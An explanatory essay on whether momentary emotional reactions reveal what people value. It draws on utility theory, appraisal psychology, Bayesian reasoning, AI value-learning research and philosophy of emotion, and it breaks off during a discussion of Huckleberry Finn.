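# Are momentary emotional reactions valid evidence of what people value?

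## What the question asks

A momentary emotional reaction is a feeling a person has while something is happening, before thinking it over, such as pleasure at a joke, irritation at a delay, or relief when a noise stops. Psychologists collect such reactions by asking people how they feel at irregular times during the day. Some economists have proposed them as a measure of welfare, and some AI developers have trained systems on them. All of this assumes that reactions reveal something about what people value. They surely do, but it is harder to say how much they reveal and about which kind of value.

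A father gets home at six and looks after his three-year-old until nine. The child refuses dinner, floods the bathroom floor and demands the same book four times. The father feels irritated for most of the evening. Yet he would have said no if a friend had offered to look after the child instead, and if asked the following week whether the evening was worth having, he would say yes.

Now give an observer the minute-by-minute record of his irritation and nothing else. The observer would probably conclude that he dislikes looking after his child, and that anyone who wished him well would arrange for him to do less of it. This is not a stupid conclusion, since he really was irritated, for hours. But he would resent the arrangement, and he could fairly complain that the observer had misunderstood him. (What parents in general report while caring for children is a matter for surveys. One father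 is enough to raise the problem.)

### Affect, emotion and mood

Affect is any feeling with a pleasant or unpleasant quality. Researchers call that quality valence, and Rust (2026), in *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States*, says it is the only defining feature on which the field broadly agrees. An emotion is a short affective response to something in particular, such as fear of a dog. Tappolet (2025), in *Foundations of Emotion*, describes emotions as typically felt experiences that arise from things of concern to the person. This is the main reason to hope that emotions might reveal values. A mood lasts longer and has no definite object. The American psychiatric manual of 1980 compared emotions to weather and moods to climate, and some researchers now treat a mood as a kind of running average of recent emotions. But usage is inconsistent, and Rust notes that the American Psychological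 Association still gives "a short-lived emotional state" as one meaning of "mood".

A momentary reaction is affect that a person feels or shows at the time of an event, before reflecting on it. Facial expressions and skin responses often fail to match what people say they feel. There is no agreed outside standard for deciding which is right, as there is for answers on a memory test, because only the person knows what they feel.

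The father may not know why he feels bad, either. Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, argues that a simple state of feeling good or bad, energized or drained, underlies every emotion and mood, and that people have no direct access to what causes it. The state is a mood until the person attributes it to some cause, which begins an emotional episode. So the father may have carried his bad temper home from a meeting and blamed it on the wet floor, in which case even a perfect reading of his face would link the feeling to the wrong event.

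### What "value" can mean

The observer is also misled by the word "value". Saying that someone values an evening with a child can mean that the evening feels good, that the person chooses it over other options, or that the person endorses it on reflection. People rarely need to distinguish these meanings because they usually apply together. Someone who enjoys a soup, for example, tends to order it again and see nothing wrong with doing so. But the father chooses his evening and endorses it even though it mostly feels bad.

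AI researchers often talk about "preferences" instead, which hides the same split. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a preference can be a disposition to choose one option, a subjective liking for it, or a judgement in its favor all things considered. These share only the idea that one option ranks above another.

A person's choices don't settle what they value, even though choosing, unlike reacting, means giving something up. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a person can click on a link without benefiting from it and without the click reflecting their values. Addiction is a more serious example. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that a model built on preferences alone treats an addict's choices as authentic, and that any attempt to exclude them has to rely on ideas about value from outside those preferences.

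The philosopher Gary Watson argued for something close to the view that reflection should settle what a person values. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. On Watson's account, she places no value at all on the child's drowning, rather than valuing it a little and finding that other considerations outweigh it. The urge is real and it is hers, but an observer who took it for one of her values would be badly mistaken.

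Watson later conceded that the early work had confused valuing a thing with judging it good. Separating the two allows feelings to be part of valuing. A person can believe that the Icelandic sagas are valuable, for example, and be unmoved by them. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, describes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account, in which valuing something for its own sake requires four things: believing it good, being susceptible to a range of emotions about it, experiencing those emotions as appropriate, and treating it as a source of reasons for action. On that account, feelings are part of valuing, but the relevant feelings range over different circumstances. One evening's irritation is a small sample of that range, which would also include the father's missing the child on a work trip.

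Kubala goes further and argues that a person can value something without believing it is valuable. In his example, Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time but gets caught up in a football tournament while living in Munich. He follows the matches, talks about the players, and is frustrated when Spain scores in the final. He feels that his frustration is appropriate, yet he still says football isn't worthwhile. If Kubala is right that Rafael values football, an observer watching him in the pub would see this, but an interviewer who trusted only his considered opinion would miss it. Kubala answers the objection that Rafael must believe in football's value at the back of his mind by arguing that the only grounds for ascribing this belief to him would be his emotions and behavior, so those would still be the evidence for what he values.

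This is why a definition cannot settle whether reactions are valid evidence. If value means what feels good, the father's irritation proves that the evening was bad for him, but if it means what he endorses, the irritation counts only if it happens to predict his verdict. Either answer comes from the choice of definition rather than from evidence. It is more useful to ask separately how well a reaction predicts feeling, choice and endorsement, and to expect different answers.

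### Four kinds of utility

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) tried to clear up a similar confusion in economics over the word "utility". Jeremy Bentham, in 1789, used it to mean pleasure and pain. Later economists used it to mean the weight an outcome carries in someone's decisions, which they inferred from the decisions themselves. The paper keeps both meanings and distinguishes two more.

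The father's evening has all four kinds of utility. Suppose he rates his feelings from −5 to +5, with 0 as neutral (the numbers are invented). *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the evening feels while it lasts. He spends two and a half hours at −1 and the last half hour, with the child asleep on his arm, at +4. If the steps on the scale are equal, Kahneman and colleagues would multiply each rating by the number of minutes it lasts and add the results, which gives −150 + 120 = −30, a slightly bad evening. *Remembered utility* is how good or bad the evening seems afterwards. Next morning he thinks of the sleeping child and gives it +2. *Predicted utility* is how good or bad he expected it to be. On the train home he was looking forward to it and would have said +3. *Decision utility* is the weight the evening has in his choices. He shows it by refusing the friend's offer, and an economist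 could measure it by finding out how much money would change his mind.

Unlike the father's case, an example from Kahneman and colleagues suggests that momentary reactions can be good evidence. A man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, and one of them gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't expect another and is equally willing to use either toaster. His choices, memories and predictions all suggest that the toasters are equally good. Only his gasp shows that one is worse, and it is clear without any theory of value that he should throw that one out.

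The toaster case is easy because only pain is at stake. Kahneman and colleagues say their theory applies where "a separate value judgment" has already made felt experience a relevant standard. Nearly everyone would make that judgment about the toaster, but many people would make it only in part, or not at all, about an evening with their child.

The sum may also leave things out. *Back to Kahneman*, a later article on the theory, sets two conditions for using it. The measurement must capture every relevant aspect of how the moment feels, and the episode must be fully independent of the other episodes it might combine with. The article argues that episodes meeting both conditions may be hard to find. The father's evening seems unlikely to meet either, because a single scale from bad to good cannot record feeling irritated and tender at once, and one evening in a childhood is not very independent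 of the others.

Survey evidence supports the worry about the single scale. Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, asked about 4,000 American adults several sets of well-being questions twice, at least two weeks apart, and looked at which answers rose and fell together. Questions asking people to evaluate their lives formed one group, while positive and negative feelings formed separate groups. Income was strongly associated with the evaluations but not consistently with felt experience. Whether a higher income appears to make life better therefore depends on which questions researchers ask.

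### What makes a reaction valid evidence

A signal is evidence of a value if it is likelier when the value is present than when it is absent. How much likelier determines how strong the evidence is. In symbols, with R for the reaction and V for the value:

odds of V after seeing R = odds of V before × P(R given V) / P(R given not V)

If the final fraction is 1, the reaction is no evidence that the person holds the value, however vivid the reaction is. If the fraction is below 1, the reaction is evidence that the person doesn't hold it.

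In the father's case, again with invented numbers, an irritated look is strong evidence about how he feels but almost no evidence about what he would choose. Suppose that fathers who are having an unpleasant time look irritated 90% of the time, and fathers who are not do so 10% of the time. The fraction for the claim that he is having an unpleasant time is 9, so an observer who began at even odds should now be 90% sure of it. Suppose also that 60% of fathers who would keep the evening if offered a way out look irritated, against 80% of those who would not. The fraction for the claim that he would keep it is 0.75, so an observer who began 90% sure of that should now be about 87% sure.

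It isn't obvious that the second fraction should be below 1. A father who did not care about the child might put on headphones and have a calm evening.

### Noise and bias

Any single reaction can mislead, and collecting more of them reduces random error but not bias. Random error pushes some readings up and others down, so it shrinks in an average. If the father's rating of an evening typically strays 2 points from his usual level at random, the average of a hundred such evenings will typically stray by only 0.2, since the error falls with the square root of the number of readings. Bias pushes every reading the same way. If the observer always records him at seven o'clock, when he is hungry, and hunger lowers his rating by 1.5 points, the average will be 1.5 points too low whether it covers a hundred evenings or ten thousand.

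A measure can give consistent results and still be wrong. Kapteyn and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same people completed a standard five-question scale of life satisfaction twice. Their two scores correlated at about 0.8, against about 0.6 for a single question. These correlations are useful for judging how noisy each measure is, but a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy would produce an even higher one.

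Bias also depends on what one is trying to measure. The father's ratings might capture his feelings perfectly but still be a badly biased measure of what he cares about, because spilled water produces a sharp, immediate feeling and being someone's father mostly doesn't. An observer who knew the size of the bias could correct for it, but measuring it requires other evidence, such as the father's choices or considered opinion.

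Choices have biases of their own. A common model of choice in AI research, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe and criticize, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero, the person picks at random, and as β grows, the person picks the best option more reliably. If one of two options is better by one unit and β is 1, the person picks it about 73% of the time. All errors in this model are random, so enough choices will reveal which option the person thinks is better. Real people also make systematic errors, such as responding to how a question is framed and weighing losses more heavily than gains, and more data of the same kind will not remove these errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that, without some assumption about how people err, behavior alone cannot rule out that a person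 is trying to get the opposite of what they want.

These problems matter in practice for a value learner, an AI system that infers what people value from data about them and acts on the result. Most work on value learners starts from behavior, but the same behavior is consistent with many values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a man who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can.

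The people who design these systems have mostly not said which meaning of "value" they intend. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The 82% partly reflects the sample, which consists of papers citing four well-known works, most of them about training models on human preferences. The 79% is a rough figure, because the readers agreed with each other on that question only about 75% of the time. Even so, the signal that designers choose often serves as their definition of value. A system that took irritation at face value would find the father a babysitter, and one that relied only on choices would let the man with amnesia keep both toasters.

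## Appraisal theories: how an emotion depends on what a person cares about

Inferring what people value from their emotions requires an account of how values produce emotions. The leading account is appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion comes from a person's assessment of how an event affects their concerns. A concern is any goal, attachment, need or standard that the event can help or harm. Because people have different concerns, the same email can delight one colleague and upset another.

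The psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus introduced modern appraisal theory, though *AppraisalCloudPCT*, a paper on emotion models for robots, traces its roots to Aristotle, Spinoza and Hume. Lazarus separated primary appraisal, which concerns whether an event matters and whether it is good or bad for the person, from secondary appraisal, which concerns what the person can do about it. According to *Am I Winning or Losing?*, a study of how people react to partial wins, Nico Frijda proposed that people pursuing a goal constantly compare how things are with how they want them to be. Ira Roseman, Klaus Scherer, Agnes Moors and others have since debated which assessments matter and how they work. *Levels of Valence* explains that the process can be unconscious, so a person can get angry without thinking "this obstructs my goal".

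### The checks

Scherer's version is among the most detailed. Suppose a woman learns from her manager that someone else got the promotion she applied for. According to Scherer, her emotion depends on how she answers roughly six questions, mostly without noticing.

- **Relevance.** Does the news touch anything she cares about? If she applied only because her manager nagged her, it may leave her cold.
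- **Help or harm.** If she wanted the job, the news is a setback. If she dreaded it and applied out of duty, the same news is welcome.
- **Expectedness.** Her manager may have promised her the job in the spring, or she may never have thought she had a chance.
- **Cause.** The manager may have favored a friend, she may have botched the interview, or the company may have run out of money.
- **Ability to cope.** Perhaps she can appeal, or has another offer.
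- **Fit with norms.** Was the decision fair by her own standards, and by other people's?

Scherer puts relevance first, groups the next three questions together as the implications of the event, and ends with coping and norms.

Different answers produce different emotions. She will probably be angry if the manager chose a friend and she thinks she can fight the decision. If the company abolished the post and nobody can bring it back, she is more likely to be sad. She may be afraid if she takes the refusal as a sign that she will soon lose her current job too. She may feel guilty if she missed the deadline and her family was counting on the money. And if she expected to be fired at the meeting, she may be relieved that she only has to stay in her current job.

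*Human Emotion Experiences Can Be Predicted on Theoretical Grounds* (Scherer and Meuleman, 2013) lists the answers that Scherer's theory predicts for four emotions. The main answers are below, with a dash where the theory makes no prediction.

| Check | Joy | Rage | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to goals | high | high | high | high |
| Help or harm | help | harm | harm | harm |
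| Clash with expectations | – | yes | yes | – |
| Cause | – | someone else, on purpose | someone or something else | chance |
| Power to change things | – | high | very low | very low |
| Fit with social standards | – | poor | – | – |

The top two rows involve her concerns most directly, and they are identical for rage, fear and sadness. The three emotions differ mostly in what she believes about the cause and about her own power. So her being upset at all is evidence about what she cares about, but which of these emotions she feels is mainly evidence about how she sees the situation.

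### How good is the evidence?

Scherer and Meuleman tested the theory with a program that predicts emotions from appraisals. Visitors to a website recalled an event that had caused a strong emotion and picked one or two of 13 words to describe the emotion. They then answered questions about 25 appraisals, and the program selected the emotion whose theoretical profile was closest to their answers. Its first prediction matched one of the person's own words in 51% of 5,969 episodes. Random guessing would have matched in at most about 15%.

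The program identified some emotions much better than others. When the researchers grouped the emotion words into four families, it put 71% of happy episodes in the right family, but only 37% of angry episodes and 5% of those involving shame or guilt. It classified most angry episodes as distress. It was better at distinguishing pleasant from unpleasant episodes, with about 88% classified correctly based on Scherer and Meuleman's counts, though labeling every episode unpleasant would have been right 75% of the time.

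In this test, people described their appraisals from memory after choosing a word for the emotion, so deciding that he was angry may lead a man to remember blaming someone. Scherer and Meuleman accept that their data cannot show that appraisals cause emotions. Records of daily life provide slightly better evidence because they show the order of events. In *The Dynamic Interplay between Appraisal and Core Affect in Daily Life*, people who appraised an event as advantageous tended to feel better by their next report. But only some appraisals predicted later changes in feeling. The researchers had expected that judging an event relevant to one's goals would make people more aroused, but it did not.

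*Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions* (Yeo and Ong, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 309 studies from several decades of such research. In it, 75% of the links that theorists had predicted were statistically significant. The average correlation for these links was 0.33, so a typical appraisal accounts for about a tenth of the variation in a typical emotion (0.33² ≈ 0.11). This is respectable for psychology, but it leaves a lot of room for error in inferring one concern from one emotion.

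Some emotions seem more informative than others. Getting what one wanted correlated 0.56 with joy, −0.31 with anger and −0.11 with fear, and the figure for fear is too small to distinguish from zero. Anger correlated at least as strongly with unfairness (0.39) and with other people being responsible (0.37) as with a thwarted goal. The most direct evidence about valuing comes from education research, where Yeo and Ong found that students who valued what they were doing more also reported more enjoyment (0.50) and less boredom (−0.40). These figures come largely from questionnaires, and a student who wants to seem keen could overstate both value and enjoyment.

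### The constructionist objection

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disputes that assessing an event triggers a distinct emotion. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain creates an emotion by interpreting bodily sensations using concepts learned from language and culture. Someone who interprets a racing heart as anger will also see another person as to blame, because blame is part of the concept of anger. Appraisals would then describe what anger is like rather than cause it. If so, the correlations that Yeo and Ong collected are expected under both theories and don't favor appraisal theory.

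The evidence for the role of concepts is mixed. *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* describes studies in which Americans sorted photographs of faces into piles that matched Western emotion categories better than piles made by people from a remote society did, as Barrett's theory predicts. But in another study, American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but not in the United States, and labels did not help them learn. All these studies are about sorting other people's emotions, so they are only indirect evidence of how people come to have emotions.

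Scherer and Meuleman regard constructionism as a revival of William James's claim that emotions are only the perception of bodily symptoms. Their better reply is that researchers have changed people's appraisals in the laboratory and observed many of the predicted changes in physiology and expression. That would be hard to explain if appraisals were only part of how people describe an emotion afterwards. But these experiments show that appraisals can cause emotional responses, not that they usually do. As Russell's account allows, the woman may be upset mainly because she slept badly, and then blame the promotion.

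### Working backwards from the emotion

If concerns help to produce emotions, an observer can try to infer the concern from the emotion, which researchers call reverse appraisal. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* (2022) gives an example from a game in which two players can cooperate or exploit each other. A player who smiles after both have cooperated probably wanted cooperation, because a purely selfish player would see the same result as a missed chance to take more money.

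An emotion depends on a person's beliefs and expectations as well as on what they care about, so an observer cannot infer what they care about from the emotion alone.

Suppose the woman looks distressed when she hears that she didn't get the promotion, and an observer wants to know whether she values it. (All the numbers here are invented.) Before seeing her face, the observer thinks she is as likely to value it as not. If she values the promotion, the probability that she looks distressed is 0.9 if she expected to get it and 0.4 if she didn't. If she doesn't value it, she might still be distressed by an unfair process, so the probability is 0.6 if the process was unfair and 0.1 if it was fair.

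The observer doesn't know what she expected or how fair the process was, and gives each possibility even odds, whether or not she values the promotion. The probability of distress is then the average of 0.9 and 0.4, or 0.65, if she values it, and the average of 0.6 and 0.1, or 0.35, if she does not. So

P(she values it, given distress) = (0.5 × 0.65) / (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.35) = 0.65

Her distress raises the observer's estimate only from 50% to 65%. Now suppose the observer learns that she never expected the promotion and that the process was fair. Given this, the probability of her distress is 0.4 if she holds the value in question and 0.1 if she doesn't. The estimate rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, or 80%, so the same expression is much better evidence when the observer knows the context.

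The four possible combinations give very different answers:

| | Unfair process | Fair process |
|---|---|---|
| She expected the promotion | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| She did not expect it | 0.40 | 0.80 |

In the bottom left cell, her distress is evidence that she *doesn't* value the promotion. The unfairness would upset most people who didn't want the job, while someone who wanted it but had no hope of getting it would often take the news calmly. An observer who assumed that distress always comes from thwarted desire would wrongly conclude that she wanted the promotion.

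Her distress in that case does reveal a value, since she evidently cares about fair treatment. According to appraisal theory, an emotion nearly always reflects some concern, but it is hard to tell which one. A bad night's sleep is a bigger problem for the inference because it can cause distress that has little to do with any concern the event affected. If it raised the two probabilities in the bottom right cell from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.3, the answer would drop from 0.8 to about 0.63.

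The observer may not learn much more about what she values by watching how long she stays upset. Brans and Verduyn (2014), in *Intensity and Duration of Negative Emotions*, asked people to recall episodes of anger, fear, sadness and three other unpleasant emotions. Appraisals were the main predictor of how intense an emotion was, but how long it lasted depended as much on what people did to manage it as on their appraisals. If she is miserable for a week, the promotion may have mattered enormously to her, or she may handle disappointment badly.

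### Can people do it?

In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether ordinary people can reason backwards in this way. In their story, Grace hears that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. She wants John either to live or to die, and she believes he was either on that plane or on a different one. Participants found out whether John survived, saw a photograph of Grace's face as she learned the outcome, and rated how plausible each combination of belief and desire was.

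Participants could tell what Grace wanted in all eight versions of the story, but in only two could they also tell what she believed. Her face did offer a clue, because the researchers had blended surprise into her expression whenever the outcome contradicted her belief, and a separate group who saw the faces without the story could spot it. Participants did better when they also saw a photograph of Grace's face while she was still waiting for the news. If she looked happy before and unhappy after, they concluded that she had been wrong about the flight. With both photographs, they rated the correct combination of desire and belief highest in all eight versions.

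Wu and colleagues explain this with a longer version of the promotion calculation. Write B for Grace's belief, D for her desire, O for the outcome, R₀ for her reaction while waiting and R₁ for her reaction to the outcome. Then

P(B, D given O, R₀, R₁) ∝ P(R₁ given B, D, O) × P(R₀ given B, D) × P(B, D)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Each new reaction multiplies in another factor, and a combination of belief and desire that makes any of the observed reactions unlikely loses ground. The researchers filled in the factors using ratings from separate groups of people. The answers they calculated correlated with participants' judgements at about 0.95 or higher in every main experiment.

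Another version of the story also gave participants an action to interpret. Grace finds some white powder at a chemical factory and puts it in John's coffee. In some cases she thinks it is sugar, and in others she thinks it is poison. When her action fitted her expression, participants could work out both what she believed and what she wanted from a single photograph. When the two conflicted, participants usually judged what she wanted from her face and changed their view of what she believed. For example, Grace wants John to live but puts the powder in his coffee thinking it is poison. He survives, and she looks happy and surprised. Participants decided that she must have thought it was sugar.

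Wu and colleagues point out that people sometimes act against their own desires, as in coercion, addiction and compulsion. In such cases, a person's emotional reaction could correct what we would infer from their choice. Encouragingly, participants mostly kept their judgment of what the person wanted, but they also invented a belief to make the action look sensible, which is less encouraging.

The experiments can't show how often people get this right in real life, because Grace is fictional. The researchers decided what she wanted and chose her expressions on the assumption that people look pleased when they get what they want. Real people hide their feelings, have mixed ones, and could want any of more than two things.

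### Which concerns are on the list?

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) shows how much depends on that last point. The study used a British game show in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Observers learned the pot's size and both players' choices, then predicted how strongly one player would feel each of 20 emotions.

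The researchers' model starts from the player's choice and infers how much he cares about money, about not ending up with less or more than the other player, and about his reputation. It then compares the outcome with what he wanted and expected, and with what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. It predicts emotions from these comparisons, using weights learned from 554 observers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its predictions agreed with those of another 1,512 observers at 0.85, while a version in which players cared only about money scored 0.66.

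For a pot of a given size, observers expected a player who stole all of it to feel about as much joy as one who split it and took half. Under the money-only version, an observer would have to explain why twice the winnings brought no more joy, and might conclude that the thief cared less about money. But observers in the study thought that players who stole cared *more* about money. The thief's joy was lower than his winnings would suggest because he also cared, at least a little, about having cheated someone on television.

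Houlihan and colleagues used observers' expectations as the benchmark and did not test whether real contestants felt as expected. Either way, an observer who leaves a concern off the list will attribute its effects to the concerns that remain.

### Language models

Someone has to write that list by hand for models like these and assign a probability to everything in it. *What's Next in Affective Modeling?* (2023) identifies this as a key limitation and instead tries giving GPT-4 written descriptions of team sports. A language model can process an event described in ordinary words, and its training text presumably covers most of the things people care about.

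It may still be weak on the beliefs that the inference needs. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, asked several models to rate how a person who felt a given emotion had appraised a situation. All of them connected emotions with goals, such as joy with getting what one wanted. But they did not reliably connect emotions with who was responsible, and Llama 3's ratings of responsibility did not differ significantly between emotions. Much stronger models have appeared since, but Wu and colleagues' participants also found desires easier than beliefs. In the promotion case, a system with this weakness could detect that the woman was unhappy with the outcome but might not be able to tell whether she wanted the job or resented the manager.

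*EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to work out the facts of a user's situation and what the user needs, then how the user is likely to appraise the situation, then what the user feels, and finally how to reply. The trained model produced better emotional outcomes and better replies than the original model across conversations about emotional support, technical problems, medical questions and peer review. However, the users in these conversations were simulated, and another model judged whether the predicted reactions were plausible. The results are evidence of better replies, but they don't establish that the model correctly identified what any real person needed.

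Even a system that did so could not determine which needs mattered most. *What Do You Care About* (2023) sets out a formal method for inferring from someone's emotions that they hold a value, but leaves ranking their values to future work. The woman might be upset about the promotion on Monday and about missing her daughter's school play on Thursday. Her reactions would show that she cares about both, but not which she would give up for the other. Comparing how upset she was might not settle this, since that could also depend on how prepared she was for each disappointment. She may have hoped for the promotion for months but known about the clash with the play since the start of term.

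## Philosophical arguments about emotions as evidence of value

A child tells a man that he looks old, and the man gets angry. Deonna and Teroni (2025), in *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?*, use a case like this to show how anger can mislead. The child only stated a fact, so there was no offense. Although the man's anger is poor evidence of an insult, it is quite good evidence that he minds looking old.

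Most philosophers who write about emotion and value ask whether emotions can justify beliefs about the things they respond to. For example, they ask whether anger can justify believing that a remark was offensive, or whether fear can justify believing that something is dangerous. Their arguments may not help someone trying to learn what a person values. If a remark about a man's age angers him, someone studying his values is more interested in how he feels about his age than in whether the remark was offensive.

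Deonna and Teroni compare a parent's pride at a daughter's graduation with a newspaper reader's indignation at a father who beat his toddler. The pride is appropriate only because the parent is attached to the daughter, but the indignation seems appropriate whether or not the reader cares about justice. This leads some philosophers to think that moral values are objective. Still, the reader has to care about justice to *feel* indignant. An observer can therefore infer a concern from either emotion without deciding whether values are objective.

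### Judgements, perceptions and attitudes

Robert Solomon defended the view that emotions are judgements. Nussbaum argues for the same view from her own experience in *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*. She was lecturing in Dublin when she learned that her mother, who was in hospital in Philadelphia, might die. On the flight home she was afraid, and also angry with the doctors, with herself, and with the flight attendants for smiling. Her mother died shortly before Nussbaum reached the hospital.

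Nussbaum argues that these feelings, unlike gusts of wind, were about something and depended on her beliefs about it. To be angry, she had to believe that someone had willingly done serious harm to her or to someone close to her. Her anger at the flight attendants faded once she reflected that they meant no offense. To fear her mother's death, she had to regard her mother as important, and she would not have feared it if her mother had mattered no more to her than a branch on a nearby tree.

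An observer can use that last step directly, because it concerns what the person cares about. If people are hardly ever afraid for someone who doesn't matter to them, fear for someone is strong evidence of caring. The concern may still be hard to identify, as with the lost promotion. A passenger across the aisle would have seen only a woman annoyed by smiling staff. The argument also may not apply to the father's bad evening, since Nussbaum excludes moods that have no object, and irritation is one of her examples.

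Christine Tappolet and Sabine Döring think emotions are like perceptions. Milona's *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion* quotes Döring's example of indignation at the harsh punishment of a toddler. The indignation makes the punishment seem unjust, much as looking at a cat on a mat makes it seem that the cat is there. *Are emotions perceptions of value (and why this matters)?* (Kurth, Crosby and Basse, 2018) describes the parallels Tappolet relies on: people can't simply decide what to see or what to fear, things in the world cause both experiences, and both can be wrong. If the analogy holds, indignation justifies believing that the punishment was unjust, in the same way that seeing an apple justifies believing that there is an apple, unless there is reason for doubt.

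Tappolet thinks values are fully objective, so in her view accurate indignation reveals something about the punishment, whoever feels it. But some emotions are also about the person who has them. Mitchell's *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* defends the perceptual view and argues that fear presents a dog as dangerous *for me*, whereas admiration for a painting is mostly about the painting. He thinks this makes fear easier to get wrong, because the person can be mistaken about the dog or about whether it threatens them. The same feature makes fear more informative to an observer who wants to learn about the person.

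Deonna and Teroni agree that emotions are experiences of value, but they deny that fear represents danger. Believing that it will rain and supposing that it will rain have the same content, but only the believer takes it to be true. Similarly, they say, fear is a way of taking a dog to be dangerous, and it consists in feeling one's body get ready to flee, attack or freeze. They argue that this is the natural starting point because fear and anger seem to differ as believing and desiring do, not as two beliefs do. Milona replies that perceptualists can distinguish fear from anger by what each represents, just as they can distinguish sight from hearing. An observer can mostly ignore this dispute, since both sides expect the same people to fear the same dogs.

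It may be that emotions don't represent values at all. Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones, in *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, argue that anyone who thinks they do must show that this explains something simpler accounts can't. They describe bacteria with internal magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field, so that the bacteria swim down to the oxygen-poor water they need. A purely mechanical account explains all of this, without supposing that the magnets represent anything. If emotions work the same way, Tappolet's theory is wrong, but a biologist could still use the bacteria to find oxygen-poor water. Anger might likewise indicate a concern without representing anything, as long as conditions are normal. (A bar magnet next to the dish would send the bacteria the wrong way.)

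### Brady's alarm

Michael Brady thinks emotions help people learn about value but do not justify beliefs about it. In a post on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2016), he argues that people normally stop looking for evidence once they perceive something, whereas an emotion makes them start looking. A driver who sees a car in the outside lane needs no further proof that it is there. A walker who is afraid of a bull wants to know whether it is dangerous, and the fear keeps the walker's attention on the bull. Deonna and Teroni say that, on this view, emotions are like alarm bells. Someone frightened by a noise in the night gets up to find out whether there is anything to fear.

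Brady claims in *Emotional Insight* that people don't ordinarily infer from their fear that they are in danger. He still thinks emotions can be more valuable than perceptions in one way, since they can lead a person to look for reasons and so understand why something matters. But this takes good habits of attention, because people tend to look for reasons that confirm what they already feel.

This is awkward for anyone who relies on momentary reactions, which by definition come before the search. In *Emotional Insight*, Brady regards it as a platitude that emotions are reactions to things "potentially significant or important to us". If he is right, a person's initial fear or anger shows only that something might matter to them. Their feelings ten minutes later, after looking into it, may be better evidence that it does.

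### Fear of flying

The standard test for these theories is a recalcitrant emotion, which persists even though the person judges that it is mistaken. *The significance of recalcitrant emotion (or, anti-quasijudgmentalism)* (D'Arms and Jacobson, 2003) discusses fear of flying in people who believe that flying is safe.

If emotions are judgements, someone who fears flying but believes it is safe judges both that the plane is dangerous and that it isn't. That makes her more confused than she seems. D'Arms and Jacobson point out that a phobic person's behavior as a whole doesn't look much like that of someone who believes in the danger. She might grip the armrest for the whole flight and yet happily put her children on the same plane. Solomon's answer was that emotions are "hasty and dogmatic" judgements, which can conflict with what a person believes on reflection. On his account, she has judged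 too quickly and can't give up the judgement. D'Arms and Jacobson think their objections apply to this version too.

Perceptualists compare her fear to seeing a straight stick look bent in water. On their view, her fear is an illusion that can exist alongside her correct judgement without contradiction. But it isn't irrational to see the stick as bent, and her fear does seem irrational. Tappolet's explanation, as Kurth and colleagues report it, is that emotions are easier to change than eyesight, so there is some hope of getting rid of the fear. That gives her a reason to work on it, but doesn't obviously explain why having it today is irrational. People can also train their palates, yet nobody thinks it irrational to be unable to tell two wines apart.

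Deonna and Teroni also think the mistake lies in the feeling, because her body is preparing for a danger that isn't there and nothing she knows about the plane amounts to a danger. On Brady's view, the trouble is that her fear persists after she has checked for danger. It holds her attention and keeps her listening to the engines. A stick that looks bent would not hold her attention in this way.

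On all these accounts she is wrong about the plane, but none implies that she is wrong to care about staying alive, or that she doesn't care about it. Recalcitrant emotions are therefore much less of a problem for an observer trying to find out what she values. iCog's *The cognitive impenetrability of recalcitrant emotions* gives another example, in which someone is jealous of their partner's friend while believing that the friend isn't attracted to the partner. The jealousy is wrong about the friend, but the person presumably does care about the relationship.

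Two cases complicate the use of emotions as evidence of what people value. D'Arms and Jacobson note that some people who seem to fear flying may really be afraid of having a panic attack on the plane, which is a different concern. Mitchell describes a person with a spider phobia whose repulsion feels like a habit rather than a response the spider deserves. Such a reaction may reveal little more than the habit.

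### Huckleberry Finn

When someone is afraid of flying, their judgement is plainly a better guide than their feeling. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses a case where the feeling seems wiser. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a white boy travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and sets off in a canoe to turn him in. Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. When two slave hunters ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says "He's white". Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong out of weakness.

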